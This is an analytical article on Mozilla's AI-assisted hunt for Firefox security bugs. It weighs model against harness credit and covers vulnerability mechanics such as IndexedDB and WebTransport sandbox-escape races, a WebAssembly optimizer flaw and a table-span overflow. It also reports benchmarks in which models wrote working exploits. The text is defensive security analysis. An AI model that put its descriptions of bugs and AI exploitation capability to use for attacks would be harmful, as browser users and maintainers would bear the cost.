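Later releases suggest that many bugs remained. Firefox 150 fixed at least 356 bugs after a four-week cycle. Six months later, Firefox 159 fixed 167 after a two-week cycle, nearly the same weekly pace. This is a crude comparison of two releases, and some of the October fixes came from outsiders. For example, the Firefox 158 advisory credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with several high-severity bugs in the JavaScript engine. Still, if the spring searches had found nearly everything, Mozilla should have had much less to fix by then.

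In April, Mozilla wrote that "the defects are finite" and that it was becoming possible to find them all. In May it was more cautious, saying it hadn't yet reached the end of the bugs in Firefox. Even if the number of old bugs is finite, engineers keep adding new code and sometimes new bugs with it. Mozilla planned to have the pipeline scan patches as they enter the codebase, which could catch some of those bugs before they reach users.

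Users' safety depends on which bugs attackers can find and use, and on how soon people install the fixes, so a count of fixed bugs doesn't measure it. One fix that breaks an attacker's only chain of bugs can protect users more than a hundred fixes for bugs that no attacker would ever have found.

In July, for instance, Mozilla (2026) released Firefox 152.0.6 to fix two critical flaws. Exploit code for both was already public, though Mozilla knew of no attacks. The two flaws would count the same in a monthly total as two sec-low bugs, but they were much more urgent than most of April's 423.

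The cost of a working attack on Firefox might be a better measure. In its April announcement, Mozilla said the industry has long aimed to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them, and even they would hesitate to waste them. If the fixes have made Firefox safer, that cost should have gone up, but Mozilla hasn't published any evidence on whether it has.

### The 12 public reports

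The 12 bug reports that Mozilla opened to the public give a better sense of what the models found, although Mozilla admits that it chose them somewhat arbitrarily. They fall into three overlapping groups:

| Type | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Old bugs | The legend element (15 years old); an XSLT lookup function (20 years old) |
| Attacks across a security boundary, including sandbox escapes | A race in IndexedDB; a race in WebTransport; a disguised NaN value; a memory leak in DNS handling; the wallpaper image; a gap in RLBox |
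| Bugs that fuzzers missed or would struggle to trigger | A WebAssembly optimization; an oversized HTML table; the color picker; an attribute of the object element |

The IndexedDB bug is an example of a sandbox escape. Websites use IndexedDB to store data on a visitor's computer, and the parent process manages part of that storage. Firefox counts how many parts of the program are using certain objects, and frees an object when its count reaches zero. An attacker who controlled a content process could send requests that interfered with one another and made the count wrong. The parent process could then free an object it was still using, which is a use-after-free in the most privileged process.

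Mozilla says the test case triggered this race reliably, even though such bugs depend on timing. The WebTransport bug is a similar race, which the agent made easier to trigger by sending thousands of certificate hashes.

The WebAssembly bug is an error in the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code while a page is running. The compiler removes unnecessary steps to make programs faster. A faulty comparison led it to remove the step that filled in a new object, even though the program still used that object. Firefox could then treat whatever was left in the object's memory as a genuine object, and an attacker might be able to use this to read or change other memory. Mozilla says its staff and outside researchers had fuzzed this code extensively.

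The HTML table bug needed only a very small test case. A table cell can span several rows, and Firefox stores the number of rows in 16 bits, which can hold values up to 65,535. It normally reduces larger numbers to fit. But HTML also allows a span of zero, which extends the cell to the end of its section of the table. A span of zero bypassed the limit, so a table with enough rows could make the stored number overflow. A person who read the code with that limit in mind might have spotted the problem, but a fuzzer would have needed to combine a span of zero with tens of thousands of rows.

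Half of the 12 public reports in the sample involve a boundary between trusted and untrusted code, which counters another of the blog post's criticisms. flyingpenguin had argued that the bugs credited to Claude were all in areas that fuzzers already covered well, and that human researchers had found all the sandbox escapes, but this was based only on the CVEs that named Anthropic and left out everything in the rollups. The post was right that most of the findings are probably memory-safety bugs, but several of the sandbox escapes are memory-safety bugs too.

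### The attacks that failed

The models' many attempts to escape the sandbox through prototype pollution failed because of a change that Mozilla had made to Firefox years earlier.

Much of the code in the parent process is JavaScript, the language that web pages use. JavaScript objects get many of their built-in features from a shared object called a prototype. If code uses a feature that an object doesn't have itself, JavaScript looks for it in the prototype. This means each object doesn't need its own copy, but an attacker who changes a prototype can alter the behavior of every object that relies on it.

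Debian's *CVE-2022-1529* summarizes a 2022 case in which the parent process used the contents of a message to look something up in a JavaScript object, and then again in the result. By choosing those contents carefully, an attacker could alter a prototype and eventually run their own JavaScript in the parent process. The attack required no memory error, so AddressSanitizer would not have detected it.

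Mozilla fixed the flaw, then tried to prevent others like it. The May post doesn't identify the preventive change, but it probably began with work recorded in Mozilla's 2022 Bugzilla entry *Try to automatically seal Object/Array/Function constructors/prototypes in the shared system global*. The engineers froze the prototypes of three basic JavaScript types so that code could no longer alter them. They described this as a follow-up to Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack widely used software for prizes.

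Freezing the prototypes was difficult because some legitimate code also changed them. Early versions of the patch caused failures in a library that Firefox's developer tools used and in a program for automated tests. The engineers had hoped to protect browser windows as well, but settled for protecting the shared environment where much of Firefox's privileged JavaScript runs. Mozilla still considered this smaller change a medium risk when approving it for Firefox 102.

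Four years later, the agents repeatedly failed to get past this protection. That is fairly good evidence that it works, because Mozilla had told them that a bug existed, which gave them reason to keep looking for a way around it. Mozilla hasn't published how many attempts there were, and another model might still find a way through. The earlier work would have added at most one fix to the monthly chart, but the engineers wrote that seeing it pay off was even more rewarding than finding and fixing more bugs.

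## How much depended on the model, and what can other projects copy?

Mozilla credits its April results to two changes within a few months. The models became much more capable, and Mozilla's engineers became much better at using them. Most public attention went to the models. According to Lenny's Newsletter, the monthly chart went viral as a story about Mythos Preview, but Grinstead thinks the harness and pipeline deserve close to half the credit.

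That split is an engineer's impression, and it would be hard to measure because the model and the harness depend on each other. Suppose an old model finds 40 bugs with the new harness, a new model finds 300 with the same harness, and neither confirms any without it. It would be correct to credit the new model with 260 of the 300 bugs, since the upgrade added that many, but also to credit the harness with all 300, since removing it would lose them all. Other projects would find it more useful to know how much a better model adds once a harness exists, and how much a harness adds to a model that anyone can use.

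### What a better model adds

In Mozilla's experience, a better model improves the whole pipeline because it is better at finding potential bugs, writing test cases that demonstrate them, and explaining their causes and effects.

The effects of the first two improvements multiply because Mozilla drops any finding without a test case. For example, a model that notices half of the bugs in some code and can demonstrate half of those would confirm a quarter of the bugs. A new model that raised both rates to 80% would confirm 64%, more than two and a half times as many, although neither rate doubled.

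Better explanations save engineers time after that. Mozilla hasn't measured this, but Carlini and colleagues have some evidence about Mythos Preview from other projects. Anthropic hired security contractors to check 198 of the model's reports, who agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. This shows that Mythos Preview was good at judging severity, but there is no matching figure for an older model to show how much better it was.

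Mozilla calls it "trivial" to swap models once the pipeline exists. The tools, the crash detection and the process for getting bugs to an engineer can stay the same. Other models in the pipeline found about 37 of the bugs fixed in April, so the pipeline was useful without Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview found far more, roughly 308.

These two figures don't give a fair ranking of the models either. Mozilla hasn't published how many searches each model ran. Fixes for some bugs that Opus 4.6 found may have shipped in February or March, and a bug doesn't count toward a model's total if another model has already reported it.

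Anthropic's work on other software gives a better idea of what Mythos Preview can do with a simple harness. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container, started Claude Code, and essentially asked it, in one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. In about a month of testing, they found thousands of flaws that they believed were high or critical severity. A strong model evidently doesn't need Mozilla's more elaborate system to find bugs.

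However, when Anthropic published those results in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Anthropic had human reviewers check its most serious findings to avoid flooding maintainers, and then had to wait for other people to fix them. Mozilla controlled its own code and had a pipeline that sent bugs to the right engineers, so it could ship 271 fixes in one release. Much of the pipeline's half of the credit is probably for helping to get bugs fixed after they were found, which a count of discoveries doesn't measure.

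### Comparing 22 bugs with 271

In its April announcement, Mozilla mentioned 22 fixes from its work with Opus 4.6 and 271 from Mythos Preview. Much besides the model had changed, so these counts don't show that the new model was 12 times better at finding bugs.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the search | Anthropic's researchers | Mozilla's engineers |
| Harness | Anthropic's | Mozilla's, built on its fuzzing system |
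| Code searched | The JavaScript engine first, then other code, for nearly 6,000 C++ files in total | Files and functions chosen by Mozilla, number unpublished |
| Length of search | Two weeks | Unpublished |
| Security bugs | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high | 14 (64%) | 180 (66%) |

Several of these differences probably helped Mythos Preview. Mozilla's engineers knew Firefox better than Anthropic's researchers did, and they had already used Opus 4.6 to improve their harness. They may also have run many more searches. But Mozilla had already fixed the bugs that Opus 4.6 found, so Mythos Preview had fewer easy ones left to find. The twelvefold difference therefore seems more likely to overstate the model's improvement than to understate it.

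The search with Mythos Preview found more bugs than the other search, but the share rated sec-high was almost the same in both. Sec-high covers a wide range of severity, so the ratings could hide a difference.

A fair test would run both models on the same version of Firefox, from before either set of fixes, with the same files, prompts, tools, and limits on time and money. Each model would search several times, because a model can find different bugs on different attempts. Engineers would rate the findings without knowing which model had produced them. To estimate the harness's contribution, Mozilla could run a second test comparing the full harness with the simple script Mozilla started from, using the same model for both.

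The result of this test could depend on whether the budget is fixed in tokens, which favors an expensive model, or in dollars, which may favor a cheap one. Prompts refined with one model may also work less well with another. Newer models' training data may include the Firefox fixes, but Mozilla could still compare Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, since both predate the fixes in Firefox 150.

Anthropic has compared the models more fairly on other software. Carlini and colleagues describe an internal benchmark of about a thousand open source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a large fuzzing program. Each model runs once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and the researchers grade its worst crash on a five-tier scale. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest tiers and a handful in the next two. It also reached the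 top tier, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

By that measure, Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many basic crashes, and its advantage was much larger for severe ones. The result may not hold for Firefox, and a basic crash may have no security consequences. But it is a reason to suspect that much of the jump from 22 to 271 came from Mozilla's harness, its knowledge of Firefox, and a larger search.

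### What the exploit benchmark measures

Anthropic has also published a more dramatic comparison involving Firefox, but it measures exploitation. Carlini and colleagues repeated the exploit experiment in which Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice. Both models worked from the same vulnerabilities, which Opus 4.6 had found in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on. Controlling them is a useful step toward an exploit.

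This experiment didn't require either model to discover bugs, so it can't show how many unknown bugs either would find. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also describes exploitation as going further than finding a bug. The 181 successes are successful attempts, not distinct bugs. Anthropic had sent Mozilla only 112 reports for the whole browser, so Mythos Preview must have exploited some of the same bugs repeatedly. Its exploits ran in a JavaScript shell, which is Firefox's JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, so they weren't complete attacks on Firefox.

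One advantage of the benchmark over the comparison of 22 with 271 is that both models worked on the same bugs. It may also be indirect evidence about Mozilla's results. To confirm the IndexedDB bug, for example, an agent had to win a race between two processes reliably, which takes some of the same skill as writing an exploit. A model that is good at writing exploits should therefore be better at producing the test cases that Mozilla requires.

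OpenAI has published a similar comparison for GPT-6 Cyber, a security-focused model that it released to selected customers on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same research harness. Changing only the model can therefore greatly increase how many vulnerabilities are exploited, but Mozilla's published figures don't support the same conclusion about finding them in Firefox.

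### What the critics asked for

The security writer Bruce Schneier broadly accepted Mozilla's account. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), he agreed that the technology favors defenders, provided they can fix bugs and get the fixes to users quickly. Some readers of his blog were less convinced. One, Clive Robinson, recommended a critical post on flyingpenguin, the site that had questioned Mozilla's CVE count, and identified its author as the security researcher Davi Ottenheimer.

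Another reader, Miguel Farah, asked how many findings Mozilla had before it removed the false positives. Mozilla still hasn't published that number, only Grinstead's count of the false positives that reached engineers.

Farah also wondered whether a regular code audit would have found as many bugs. Mozilla came close to conceding this in April, when it said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The models' advantage would then be speed or cost. Mozilla can reasonably point to the bugs that had survived 15 or 20 years of testing and review, which suggests that nobody was going to find them soon. But Mozilla hasn't published what the project cost, so nobody outside can compare it with an equally expensive audit by people.

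Anthropic's searches give a rough idea of the computing cost. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. The run that found the worst OpenBSD bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues caution that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed.

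Searching 6,000 Firefox files once at $20 a run would cost $120,000. Mozilla's real bill could be very different, since Firefox is large and slow to build, and some files are worth searching several times. The estimate also excludes the work of the more than 100 people who contributed code, and that work may well have cost more than the models.

Anthropic gave Mozilla early access to an unreleased model, and Mozilla's praise was valuable publicity for Anthropic. One pseudonymous reader of Schneier's blog called the episode stage-managed to sell Mythos, or to sell Anthropic before its planned stock market listing. The reader offered no evidence that Mozilla had misreported anything, but a partner can create a flattering impression just by choosing which numbers to publish.

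Mozilla's best reply was to make 12 bug reports public months earlier than usual, partly to support its assessment of the models. Other engineers can use them to confirm that the bugs are real, but not to check how much credit the model deserves. Grinstead's 50-50 split of the credit doesn't fit a purely promotional story about Mythos, though it gives the other half to Grinstead's own team.

### Can Mozilla find every bug?

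Mozilla's boldest claim in April was that Firefox's defects are finite and that "we can finally find them all". It reasoned that Firefox's bugs can only get so complicated, because engineers design the browser in modules so that people can understand it. Mozilla had found no category of bug that people could find but Mythos Preview couldn't. Attackers have long had an advantage because they can spend months looking for one bug that automated tools miss. If the tools can find everything a person can, that advantage should shrink.

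The weak point in this argument is that Mozilla can examine only the bugs that people or models have found. A bug may also seem easy for a human researcher to find once a model has explained it, even if no researcher would have thought to look there.

One of Schneier's readers objected on theoretical grounds, citing Turing and Gödel. Turing proved that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and similar limits apply to many other questions about programs. These limits don't prevent Mozilla from finding every bug in one particular browser. The reader's more practical objection was that people find more bugs every time they look harder, and later evidence fits it well.

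Some of that evidence comes from OpenAI's November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*. OpenAI's researchers used GPT‑6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity. According to Bot Mutiny, they also showed that 30 known issues were more serious than Mozilla had thought. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Mozilla's engineers evidence, reproducible tests and suggested fixes, much as Anthropic had in February. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) notes that Mozilla has begun distributing the updates.

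Those 81 bugs are almost half as many as the 180 high-severity bugs that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150, and they turned up after Mozilla had been searching for months. News coverage of the announcement doesn't give their ages. Mozilla's searches must have missed any that were already in Firefox in April, while any newer ones would show that engineers are still adding serious bugs.

Mozilla tries to assume the worst when it rates bugs, yet it had still underrated the 30 upgraded issues, so a closer look at a known bug can evidently be worthwhile.

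Mozilla is also still finding serious bugs itself. *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026), published on November 17, lists two more high-severity flaws and credits both to Mozilla. One is a use-after-free in audio and video playback. In April, Robinson called the 271 bugs a "low water mark" from a first run, which now looks more accurate than Mozilla's talk of finding them all.

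The claim that the defects are finite may still be true. If Firefox stopped changing, repeated searches should eventually find much less. But its engineers keep changing it, and Mozilla acknowledged in a footnote that if AI tools write code that people can no longer understand, bugs may become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. Mozilla therefore considers it essential to keep browser code understandable to humans.

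### Scanning patches as they arrive

As of May, Mozilla planned to search new code for bugs as well as old. The team intended to add AI analysis "in the near future" to its continuous integration system, which automatically builds and tests changes to Firefox. An agent would then examine each patch as it landed, instead of searching a whole file. Mozilla expected this to work at least as well, because models can handle many forms of context.

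Searching a patch has advantages because it is usually much shorter than a file, and the engineer who wrote it still remembers what it is supposed to do.

But a patch can be dangerous because of code it doesn't touch, as the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw shows. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and numbers them. Code from 2003 used 65,535 to mean "no slice", which was harmless because real videos have only a few slices per frame. In 2010, programmers reorganized the code and turned this old mistake into a vulnerability. An attacker could then make a video with so many slices that a real one was numbered 65,535, and FFmpeg would write outside its memory. An agent checking the 2010 change would have needed to notice the assumption made in 2003.

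It is unclear whether Mozilla has put patch scanning into regular use. In their November newsletter, Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote that Mozilla continues to use frontier models to find and fix security bugs, but didn't mention scanning patches.

### What other projects can copy

Mozilla advises other software teams to start now, with a prompt as simple as its own first ones, and to improve it by watching what the agent does. Mozilla has since added a lot of software around its search loop, but says the basic instruction has hardly changed.

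Teams have little reason to wait for a better model. A team that starts early can fix some bugs immediately and will have a working system when the next model arrives, as Mozilla did. A team starting today can also use public models stronger than Opus 4.6, the model Mozilla began with.

Other projects can easily copy the prompt, but it is harder to find a success signal as clear as AddressSanitizer. Carlini and colleagues had not encountered a false positive in their FFmpeg search because the tool could confirm each crash. AddressSanitizer can't help a team detect a website flaw that shows one customer another customer's records, since nothing crashes. That team could create two test accounts, put a secret in one, and count a search as successful only if the agent reads the secret while using the other. This would work well for that kind of flaw, but the team would need different checks for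 other kinds.

Mozilla had also invested in fuzzing and automated testing for years before it started. Lenny's Newsletter lists such investment among the lessons from Grinstead's interview, as a reason some teams are far ahead. A project that takes a day to build by hand, or has no reliable tests, would probably gain more at first from fixing those problems than from improving its prompts. Mozilla's released tools can help people test Firefox, but other projects will have to connect agents to their own software.

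Fixing the bugs may be the hardest part for a small project. If two volunteers can review only five security patches a month, an agent that finds 60 bugs will leave them with a dangerous backlog. They could search one component at a time and fix its bugs before starting the next. AI companies may make this easier when they provide patches as well as reports. InternetUA reports that OpenAI gave Linux developers 304 critical findings along with proposed fixes, but the developers still have to review them.

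Getting a patch to users can also be harder for other projects. Mozilla can send Firefox updates directly to users, while the maintainers of a software library may have to wait for many other companies to include the new version in their products. Some Firefox users are slow to update too. A commenter on Schneier's post realized from reading it that they hadn't bothered to update Firefox on Android.
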